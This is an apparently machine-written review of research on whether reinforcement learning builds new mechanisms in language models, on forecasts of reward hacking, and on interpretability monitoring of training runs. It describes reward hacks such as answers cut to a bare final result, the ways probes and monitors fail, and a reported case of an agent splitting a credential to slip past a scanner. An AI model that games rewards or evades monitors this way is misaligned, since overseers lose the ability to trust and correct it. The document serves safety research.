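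The data do not establish Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning built a mechanism for connecting memory with context that the starting model lacked. Before reinforcement learning, the model with separate skills answered 35 percent of combined questions of a familiar kind and 24 percent of those involving a relation absent from its practice questions, so it could evidently connect the two skills some of the time. The gap at 512 samples comes from the questions it never got right, and 512 failures in a row only show that its success rate on each of these questions is probably below 0.6 percent.

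The change in the model's mistakes fits the team's interpretation. Before reinforcement learning, the first error came on average 18.5 percent of the way through the model's reasoning, and 86 percent of these errors concerned facts in the prompt. Afterwards, the first error came 72 percent of the way through, and 70 percent of the errors concerned memorised facts. But a strengthened old mechanism could produce the same shift. Cheng and colleagues leave finding the attention heads involved to future work.

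### Degrees of reachability

The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a behaviour can be reachable with a million samples and out of reach with a hundred. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviours it can produce in practice within a given budget for sampling, search and training. Strict possibility would be useless as a criterion, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability. Their scheme has four regimes:

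| Regime | In the base model | What training does or needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The behaviour is common | Training makes it more consistent |
| Tail reweighting | It is rare but appears in many samples | A reward picks out the rare cases and amplifies them |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | It lies behind a series of unlikely steps | Training needs search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps |
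| Unsupported | It practically never occurs | Training needs new information or a different model |

The paper argues for a way of thinking and contains no experiments. It is useful here because it allows one to calculate how much pure reweighting can do. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, and the ideal result of such training is

$$q(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

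where $p_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of answer $y$, $R(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a trick earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the base model uses the trick once in 10,000 answers. With $\beta=0.2$, training multiplies the odds of the trick by $e^5$, or about 150, and the model then uses it in 1.5 percent of its answers. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the model uses the trick in 69 percent of its answers. Nothing new has formed in either case, yet a developer who took 512 samples from the base model would have had only a 5 percent chance of seeing the trick. Premise 4 of the argument about monitoring, that reweighting acts on something already present, holds here, but the developer would get very little practical warning.

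### Misalignment from reward hacking

The debate about reasoning concerns capabilities, but reinforcement learning can also change dispositions. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that wider misalignment appeared when a model learned to hack its reward. If the two arrive together, developers need a warning while hacks are still rare, because waiting until hacking is common would be too late to prevent the misalignment. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites this work among the evidence that reinforcement learning can find initially rare hacks and rapidly amplify them.

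*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) reports the order of events in one reward-hacking run. A model learned to answer biomedical questions with a search tool, and an automatic checker supplied part of its reward. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the reward levelled off around step 50. The model's answers became much shorter around step 60, it began to avoid searching around step 110, and it began mixing in words from other languages around step 140. In a comparison run, a checker with a weaker signal gave lower but stable rewards, and none of these changes occurred.

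An alarm triggered when rewards level off would have come about 10 steps before the first shortcut and 90 before the last. But rewards also level off when a model masters a task without shortcuts, so the alarm would need a second signal. A single comparison run gives almost no information about its false-alarm rate.

Tests on separate questions can miss a hack. In one of the maths runs that Du and colleagues describe, the model learned to write only the final answer in its wrapper, so its answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. The same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length for problems outside the training set. To notice the hack, a developer would have had to read the model's answers during training.

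Another common warning sign is distance from the starting model, usually measured by the KL divergence, which captures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that severe over-optimisation of a reward routinely occurs even under strict limits on this distance. A large distance also doesn't reliably indicate large changes inside the model. In Rojas Nunez and colleagues' experiment on science questions, reinforcement learning moved the outputs further from the original model's than fine-tuning did, but preserved more of the circuit.

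### Forecasts of reward hacking

Deng and colleagues point out that a model that loses reward whenever a hack detector fires may learn to hide its hacks, and that complex training environments make it hard to close every loophole in advance. They therefore tried to predict the onset of hacking before a run starts. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

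In the experiments, how often the starting model hacked did not fully determine when it reached the onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it than models that hacked less. The same starting model also reached it at very different times when the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of answers per problem changed, and the timing differed between repeated runs with identical settings.

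Deng and colleagues built a simulator that ignores the model's weights. For each training problem it keeps three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws a batch of answers $B_t$ from these probabilities $S_t$ and then updates them, in simplified form, by

$$S_{t+1}\propto\alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t).$$

The factor $\alpha$ scales each existing tendency up or down, and the term $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty above) can add a tendency that was absent. Both depend on the whole batch, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacks on other problems more likely. The team fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to real training runs.

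After fitting the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the researchers used it to forecast eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model, and compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each set-up. Its forecasts of the median onset of hacking were off by 11.3 percent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same set-up gave an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67, because so few runs give a noisy median. The researchers also used the simulator to choose an order of problems that delayed the onset by 96.6 percent. Ordering problems from easy to hard had made hacking worse.

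These are real forecasts across model sizes, but the simulator needs earlier runs in which models hacked in the same environment, and a detector that recognises the hacks. The experiments involved two known loopholes in programming tasks. Half of the answers are already hacks by the defined onset, so the definition is more useful to someone who wants to save a training run than to someone who fears wider misalignment.

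EleutherAI, a research group, tried to measure how often a model uses exploits while they are too rare to sample directly. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits, had the copy write reasoning, and used the beginnings of that reasoning to nudge the original model into exploiting. They then used importance sampling to correct for how unlikely the original model was to begin that way on its own. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. But their trend perfectly separated the types of exploit that later emerged from those that didn't, although the researchers warn that the prediction task may not be realistic. The method can't reveal an exploit that nobody has thought of, because a developer needs examples of the exploit to fine-tune the copy.

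For a third forecast, Abahana and colleagues (2026) compared successive checkpoints of models trained on human preferences, according to Barez and colleagues. They counted a transition between checkpoints as reward hacking if the reward was high while quality as users would see it fell, and as collapse if both fell. They predicted future reward hacking from diagnostics such as the reward model's uncertainty, the model's drift and the diversity of its outputs. The predictions had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen case of hacking gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless case 82 percent of the time.

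That is well above the 50 percent of a coin toss, but too low for a reliable alarm. If the risk scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5 percent of harmless cases catches only 36 percent of hacks. Among 1,000 cases, 100 of them hacks, it would flag 36 hacks and 45 harmless cases.

### What can sampling the starting model rule out?

If a developer takes 1,000 samples from the starting model and never sees a behaviour, its true rate on those prompts could still be as high as 0.3 percent. Reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviours that are much rarer than that. The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues collected contain over 19.3 million sampled answers, or about 59,000 per run. A hack that the starting model produces once in 20,000 answers would appear about three times in a run of that size even if training never strengthened it, and the algorithm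 would reward it each time. A 1,000-sample check would have a 5 percent chance of finding it.

The developer would need nearly 180,000 samples, about three times the number in the run, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing any given behaviour expected to occur at least once in the run. The samples would have to come from the same prompts, and somebody would have to recognise the behaviour in them. Recognising success is easier when testing whether a model can solve a maths problem, because a program can check every answer.

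Even that many samples describe only the starting model. Suppose a harmful strategy has two steps, each with a chance of one in 1,000, so that the starting model completes it once in a million attempts. If the first step earns some reward by itself, training makes it common, and the whole strategy then occurs about once in 1,000 attempts. A developer who takes a few thousand samples at each later checkpoint would catch this, unless the second step also becomes common between two checkpoints.

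## What would interpretability monitoring of a frontier training run involve?

Developers can't tell from samples of the starting model what training will build later, so some researchers want to examine the model's internals repeatedly while it trains. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* compares studying finished models to performing an autopsy. It argues that developers should look for precursors of unsafe behaviour during training, when they can still act on them.

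A developer would run the same texts through every checkpoint, record the activations and compute metrics from them. The changes they can detect depend on the metrics they choose.

### Probes and fixed directions

The option that needs the least compute is a linear probe or a fixed direction such as a persona vector. Once the developer has used labelled examples of a concept, such as deception, to find a direction $w$, the score for an activation $h$ at any checkpoint is $w\cdot h+b$. The seven-trait monitor for emergent misalignment works in much the same way, and it usually triggered at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test.

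A score of this kind changes only when activations move along $w$. In a model with 4,096 activation dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, with $w$. If a new mechanism writes its output in such a direction, less than 2 percent of the movement affects the score. A new way of deceiving users might share a direction with familiar ones, in which case the probe would work, but nobody can check this in advance for an ability that no earlier model had.

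The directions that probes rely on also change during training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) tracked features through the pretraining of two Pythia models. Around step 1,000, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, and they kept turning more slowly after that. A probe fitted at step 500 would probably be useless at step 2,000, and developers would have to keep refitting their probes even later in training.

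### How a crosscoder works

To follow features whose directions change, Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that researchers fit to several checkpoints at once. Like the autoencoder that Du and colleagues fitted to pooled checkpoints, it has a single list of features for all of them, but each feature can point in a different direction at each checkpoint. If $a_t(x)$ stands for the activations of checkpoint $t$ on token $x$, it computes

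$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t E_t\,a_t(x)+b\Big),\qquad \hat a_t(x)=D_t\,f(x)+c_t.$$

Here $f(x)$ lists how active each feature is on the token, and $\sigma$ sets weak activities to zero. All checkpoints contribute to $f(x)$, but each has its own decoder $D_t$, which turns the features back into that checkpoint's activations. Column $i$ of the decoder, $d_{t,i}$, is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$. The researchers choose the matrices $E_t$ and $D_t$ and the offsets $b$ and $c_t$ to minimise

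$$\sum_t\lVert a_t(x)-\hat a_t(x)\rVert^2+\gamma\sum_t\sum_i\Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert d_{t,i}\rVert\big).$$

The first sum is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty of strength $\gamma$ on using many features at a time.

Suppose feature 12 stands for plural nouns, and an early checkpoint doesn't represent plural nouns yet. A long $d_{t,12}$ for that checkpoint would make the reconstruction worse and add to the penalty, so the fitting process shrinks it to almost nothing. The length of $d_{t,12}$ therefore traces the feature's history. Lengths of 0.02, 0.03, 0.6 and 0.9 at four successive checkpoints would mean the feature appeared between the second and the third. If the length stays at 0.9 while the direction changes, the feature already existed and has only rotated.

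Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation by training linear probes to detect each feature from the activations of each checkpoint. The longer the decoder direction, the smaller the probe's error, with an average correlation of −0.87. So the length indicates how easily a linear probe can detect the feature, but not whether the model uses it.

### What crosscoders have found in pretraining

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 32 of each model's 154 public checkpoints. Early in training, the models mainly learned how often single words and pairs of words occur. Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some gradually and some abruptly, and peaked at various later times. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60 percent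 of the checkpoints.

The timing is less precise for features that formed late. Of the 32 checkpoints, 20 come before step 10,000, and the last eight are about 14,000 steps (nearly 30 billion tokens) apart. In that part of the run, a feature that formed in a few hundred steps would look the same as one that took 10,000.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits what Howe and others found for attention heads, but Howe measured a strong induction score in Pythia models earlier, after about 2.1 billion tokens, which is step 1,000. An induction head is identified by where it attends, whereas an induction feature is a direction in one middle layer that becomes active on repeated patterns. A developer who relied on the features in that layer might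 have dated the start of induction thousands of steps too late.

To connect features with behaviour, the team used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb must agree with an earlier noun. Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features for the phrase that separates the noun from the verb. Three of these later features each contributed most to the model's performance at different points in training. Ablating a few tens of features disrupted the performance, and keeping only a few tens recovered it. These are causal tests, but on simple tasks that the researchers had picked beforehand.

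Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, built a causal measure into the comparison itself. They estimated how much ablating a feature would change the model's preference for the grammatical sentence at each checkpoint, then computed each checkpoint's share of the total. For feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$, with estimated effect $I_i^c$, the share is

$$\frac{|I_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|I_i^{c'}|}.$$

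In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50 percent to over 90 percent within the first 4 billion tokens, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. But the features the model used for the task kept changing. One feature detects nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". Of its total importance across three checkpoints, none came at 1 billion tokens, 18 percent at 4 billion and 82 percent at the end. For a feature that detects prepositions, 99 percent came at the end.

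A behavioural test of agreement would have shown no change after 4 billion tokens. This is a reason to monitor the model's internals, but it also supports Hoogland and colleagues' worry that important changes will be hard to pick out, since thousands of features form during an ordinary run.

Both studies are also retrospective. Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints by looking at where accuracy and activations had shifted. In Ge and colleagues' crosscoders, every feature's activity depends on all 32 checkpoints, so a feature's history at step 5,000 draws on information from the last checkpoint, at step 143,000. A developer at step 5,000 could fit a crosscoder only to the checkpoints saved by then, and the crosscoder might not learn a half-formed feature. Researchers could test this on public checkpoints by fitting a crosscoder to the first ten, then to the first eleven and so on,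 and noting when each important feature first appears.

The choice of text also affects which features a crosscoder learns. Ge and colleagues fitted their crosscoders on 800 million tokens of general text. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear there only 80 times, so learning a feature for it would barely reduce the crosscoder's training loss. A developer worried about a rare and dangerous subject would have to add text about it.

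Crosscoders also take a lot of compute. Each checkpoint adds an encoder and a decoder, so memory and computing time grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The largest crosscoder for the small Pythia model has 98,304 features for activations with 768 dimensions, which comes to about 151 million weights per checkpoint. Across all 32 checkpoints it has 4.8 billion weights, thirty times as many as the model itself, and it covers only one of the model's layers.

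Bayazit and colleagues estimate that comparing two checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model takes 6 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and comparing three takes 12 hours. Comparing each of 500 checkpoints with the one before it would take about 3,000 hours. Training the model on 286 billion tokens would take about 3,800 hours on the same processor, by the usual rule of thumb for training compute and assuming 40 percent of its peak speed. Comparisons could take much less compute relative to training for a frontier model, which trains on far more text, as long as they don't need more text too. But Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulties when comparing many checkpoints of models with more than 7 billion parameters.

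### Could an old dictionary reveal a new mechanism?

A developer could use less compute by fitting one dictionary of features and reusing it throughout training. For example, it might fit a sparse autoencoder at step 50,000 and use it to reconstruct the activations of every later checkpoint. If the model begins to use a direction that the dictionary lacks, the reconstruction error should rise, so the developer could detect a new mechanism without knowing what it does.

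The crosscoder experiments don't test this idea directly, but they show that old features keep rotating, which could hide a new feature. If a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.95 with its old direction, the old direction explains $0.95^2$, or about 90 percent, of the feature's variance. If all features rotate that far, up to 10 percent of the total variance goes unexplained even though nothing new has formed. A new feature that carries 0.1 percent of the variance would add at most 0.1 percentage points to the error, a hundredth of what rotation might add.

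The error might also not rise, because a dictionary with many more features than dimensions can often approximate an unfamiliar direction by combining familiar ones. More features would then be active at once, so the developer should track that number along with the error. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which studies the part of a model that turns its final activations into word predictions, gives an idea of how far the two measures can diverge. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, a single dictionary spanning all checkpoints explained almost as large a share of the variance as separate dictionaries did, within 0.1 at every checkpoint. But it used only 1.9 to 3.5 percent of its features at a time, compared with 11 to 14 percent for the separate ones. Both measures were taken on data that the dictionaries had been fitted to, so they don't show how well an old dictionary would fit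 a new checkpoint.

Some new mechanisms would leave both numbers unchanged. For example, in the sudden jumps that Baherwani and colleagues studied, mainly the attention patterns were new. Familiar features then become active in new contexts, and the old dictionary can still reconstruct them well. The method therefore seems weakest at detecting new combinations of old parts, which may be most of what reinforcement learning adds when it adds anything.

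A developer could improve the odds by first adjusting the old directions to the current checkpoint and then looking for a pattern in the remaining error. A single direction that accounts for a growing share of that error would be more suspicious than a general rise in it. The developer could then compare the earlier and current checkpoints with a crosscoder, which can distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Checkpoints saved just before and after induction heads form would make a good first test.

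### Measures of the whole network

Other measures reduce the whole network to one number. Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used one called RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. If $p_i$ is the share of dimension $i$ in the total spread of the activations (strictly, its share of the sum of their singular values), the measure is

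$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Activations spread equally across four dimensions have a score of 4. If one dimension has 97 percent of the spread and the other three have 1 percent each, the score is about 1.2.

In OLMo and Pythia models, the loss fell almost steadily throughout pretraining, so it gave no sign of three phases in the geometry of the activations. First the activations collapsed onto a few dominant directions. Then they expanded into many as the models memorised more short word sequences, and later they contracted again as the models got better at using distant context.

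But dividing a whole pretraining run into three phases is far too coarse to reveal a single skill. If activations use 1,000 dimensions equally, adding one more raises the score only from 1,000 to 1,001. Barez and colleagues describe combining many such metrics in a statistical model that divides the run into phases and marks each switch between them as a place to look more closely. That would help detect a change that moves several metrics a little, but the developer would still have to find out what changed.

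Estimating the local learning coefficient separately for each attention head can help with that. According to the survey, researchers who did so discovered a previously undescribed circuit that deals with common sequences of tokens, which may have gaps between them. They hadn't specified in advance what kinds of heads to look for, and a monitor for unknown mechanisms must also work without that information. So far, though, researchers have only done this in toy models, because the estimates take so much compute.

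| Method | What the developer must choose beforehand | When it would respond to a new mechanism | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe or direction | A concept and labelled examples | If the mechanism moves activations along the chosen direction | Directions rotate during training |
| Crosscoder | Texts and a layer | If it adds a feature there | High cost, and untested on a run still in progress |
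| Error of an old dictionary | Texts, a layer and a starting checkpoint | If it uses a direction the dictionary can't approximate | Rotation of old features also raises the error |
| Whole-network measure | Very little | If it changes a large part of the network | Doesn't identify the change |
| Behavioural test | A task | Once it affects the answers | Little warning when the ability arrives suddenly |

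### From an alarm to a response

An alarm is of little use unless somebody has decided what to do about it. Barez and colleagues propose a loop with four steps:

1. Monitor a quantity at each checkpoint, such as a score for one capability or a progress measure.
2. Define in advance which values are acceptable and what will happen if the quantity leaves that range.
3. Intervene if it does, for instance by changing the data, adding a constraint to the training or going back to an earlier checkpoint.
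4. Re-evaluate the model to make sure the capability is gone and doesn't return as training continues.

They report that no published system runs this loop from end to end at scale, although researchers have demonstrated individual steps. Persona vectors, developed by Runjin Chen's team, come closest, but only for fine-tuning. Developers can use the vectors to track a model's drift, flag risky data before training, and limit how much of a trait the model picks up by steering it along that trait's vector while it trains.

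Defining an acceptable range is harder for a frontier run than for fine-tuning. A developer needs many harmless runs to learn how much a quantity varies when nothing is wrong. That is feasible when fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters, but nobody trains dozens of frontier models with the same recipe. The thresholds would have to come from smaller models, and the seven-trait monitor's thresholds didn't always carry over to a larger model.

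Going back to an earlier checkpoint may not be enough by itself to stop a mechanism from forming again. The survey describes experiments by Frankle and colleagues (2020) in which researchers restarted training from various checkpoints with different random noise. Restarts from early checkpoints could reach quite different solutions, while restarts from later ones tended to reach solutions with no loss barrier between them, so the noise no longer made much difference. A developer who rolls back late in a run and continues with the same data should therefore expect the same mechanism to form again.

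Changing the data can work, at least if the developer does it early. Deep Ignorance (O'Brien et al.) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models did not acquire the knowledge, and adversarial fine-tuning did not easily bring it out. However, filtering mid-run can only prevent further learning, and it is still unclear whether filtering remains effective and affordable at frontier scale.

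The last step has to cover more than the capability that set off the alarm. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Borkar and colleagues (2025) in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of what remained.

### What OpenAI monitors during training

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors reinforcement learning by reading the model's internals. OpenAI published it after its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and after early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability.

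The system's classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates. When they detect something concerning, automated investigators with more computing power examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole course of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to human teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

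OpenAI requires this monitoring for models at least as capable as its model Sol, during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. In August 2026 it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored.

This is runtime monitoring, which looks for signs that an agent is doing something dangerous now. A test for a new mechanism looks for a computation that one checkpoint supports and earlier ones didn't. An agent that has just become able to break into computers but spends its time on maths problems might not trigger any runtime alarm. An agent can also do harm with skills it has had for months, which a test for new mechanisms might not detect.

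OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of harm that doesn't obviously need any new skill. After a scanner blocked an agent for sending an access credential, the agent split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. OpenAI says that earlier models stopped when they ran into such limits, whereas this one often kept trying. The company responded with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable alone. The change in persistence might have come from a new mechanism or from reweighting, and the behaviour doesn't show which.

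Runtime monitoring could provide data for comparing checkpoints. If the same classifiers run throughout reinforcement learning, a developer can plot how often they fire per million tokens and see whether the rate is rising. But the classifiers only detect concepts that somebody chose, and the directions they use may go out of date as training changes the model.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and held back its largest planned run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. It intervened in frontier training and then re-evaluated, which resembles the last two steps of the loop. But it was responding to an incident and preliminary evidence about hacking ability, not to an internal measurement leaving a range it had set in advance.

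### A hundred monitors and five hundred checkpoints

Since each probe covers only one concept, a developer would want many. Suppose the developer applies 100 probes to each of 500 checkpoints, and each reading has a 1 percent chance of being a false alarm. The 50,000 readings would produce an average of 500 false alarms, or five a day in a 100-day run. Stopping training for an hour after each one would add about three weeks to the run.

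If the monitors err independently, at least one gives a false alarm at 63 percent of the checkpoints. If one dangerous transition happens during the run and one monitor detects it, that will be the only real alarm among about 501. People who have dismissed several hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss the real one too.

Each monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 50,000 to bring the average down to one false alarm per run. By the formula applied to Howe's negatives, showing that a monitor meets this rate would take about 150,000 harmless checkpoints without a false alarm. That is 300 complete runs, even if neighbouring checkpoints are treated as independent.

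A developer could require a monitor to go off at two checkpoints in a row. This would reduce the 500 false alarms to about five if errors were independent, but neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so a monitor that is wrong about one will often be wrong about the next. If a false alarm repeats half the time, about 250 remain. The rule also delays every real alarm by one checkpoint, which matters when the transition is short.

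Following up each alarm with a better test is more promising, and OpenAI's runtime system has the same structure. Suppose the second test correctly dismisses 95 percent of false alarms and confirms 90 percent of real ones. Then 25 false alarms remain, or one every four days, which a team could investigate by hand. But the developer would also wrongly dismiss one real alarm in ten. It is also unclear what the second test would be for changes that nobody has a name for.

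### Would frequent behavioural tests do as well?

A developer could instead test the model's behaviour more often. Short questions would take little compute. A thousand answers of 500 tokens each come to 500,000 tokens per checkpoint, or 250 million for 500 checkpoints, which is negligible beside a training run on 10 trillion tokens. Tests in which an agent spends hours trying to break into a network would take far more. A hundred attempts of 10 million tokens each come to a billion tokens per checkpoint and 500 billion over the run, a twentieth of the tokens in the training data.

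Developers can also learn more from a model's behaviour than whether its answers are right, without understanding its internals. The survey describes work by Chang and colleagues (2024), who tracked the loss on a million individual tokens across five pretraining runs and found sudden changes at consistent points in each run. Jones and colleagues (2025) studied rare harmful responses. They found that the highest probabilities of a harmful response in a small set of prompts grow predictably with the number of prompts, so they could estimate the risk for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tried.

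How often a developer tests can matter more than what the test measures. If a company runs its full evaluations each time training compute has grown fourfold, it would evaluate a single run a quarter of the way through and at the end. Of 500 evenly spaced checkpoints, 374 would fall between those two evaluations. A model can change much faster during fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports on twelve models fine-tuned on medical data. For eleven of them, the last safe checkpoint came within the first four training steps, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint.

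The case for internal monitoring is strongest where behaviour is a poor guide. Bad answers may be too rare for a test to find, as in some of the experiments with GPT-4o's toxic persona. A model partway through pretraining may have much of the ability a test measures but be unable to follow the test's instructions. And a model might behave well because it can tell it is being tested. A developer can also use continuous scores or a little fine-tuning in the first two cases. In the third, internal monitoring helps only if the measurement itself doesn't change under testing.

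### Access for outsiders

Independent researchers need intermediate checkpoints to do any of this. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives customers validation scores during training but no way to evaluate and select intermediate states of the model. The paper recommends that such services automatically flag shifts towards misaligned answers so that customers can stop training in time.

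*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested checkpoints of frontier models through a programming interface. Evaluators cannot use probes or crosscoders through an interface that returns only text. The rules the paper cites leave developers considerable discretion. Anthropic promises outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them when "available and feasible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations.

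Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. This has been attempted twice. In March 2026, one person from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Both projects examined the behaviour and oversight of agents, and neither compared the internals of successive checkpoints.

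The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously and to cover a model's alignment over its whole life, which would include training. Companies worry about trade secrets, and a series of checkpoints would reveal a lot about how they train their models. Having evaluators work on site eases that concern, because the checkpoints never have to leave the building. Storage is a smaller problem. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 500 checkpoints need about a petabyte, and several times that if the developer wants to be able to resume training from any of them.

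### Training against a monitor

A monitor may stop working if developers also use it to train the model. If training rewards low scores on a deception probe, the model can become more honest, or its activations can change so that the probe no longer detects the deception.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using probes for harmfulness or dishonesty as the only training signal. When they kept the probe fixed, its score soon improved but the harmful behaviour remained. When they refitted the probe after each training step, the models became substantially less harmful and more honest. A probe trained from scratch on the final model still detected harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as one trained on the original model.

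So training against a probe doesn't necessarily destroy the information that a monitor needs. But the original fixed probe stopped being useful, and a developer who kept trusting it would have concluded that the problem was solved. Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the property, which nobody has for an unfamiliar mechanism. The result also comes from brief fine-tuning of fairly small models, with a penalty that kept them close to the original models.

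A monitor that is kept out of the training objective can still lose some of its value if the developer repeats training until no alarm goes off. Suppose each new attempt removes a bad disposition 20 percent of the time, and the monitor misses 5 percent of the models that still have it. Out of 100 attempts, 20 pass because the disposition is gone and 4 pass because the monitor missed it, so one in six of the models that pass still has the disposition. A second monitor that plays no part in deciding which model to accept would catch most of these, provided it doesn't miss the same ones.
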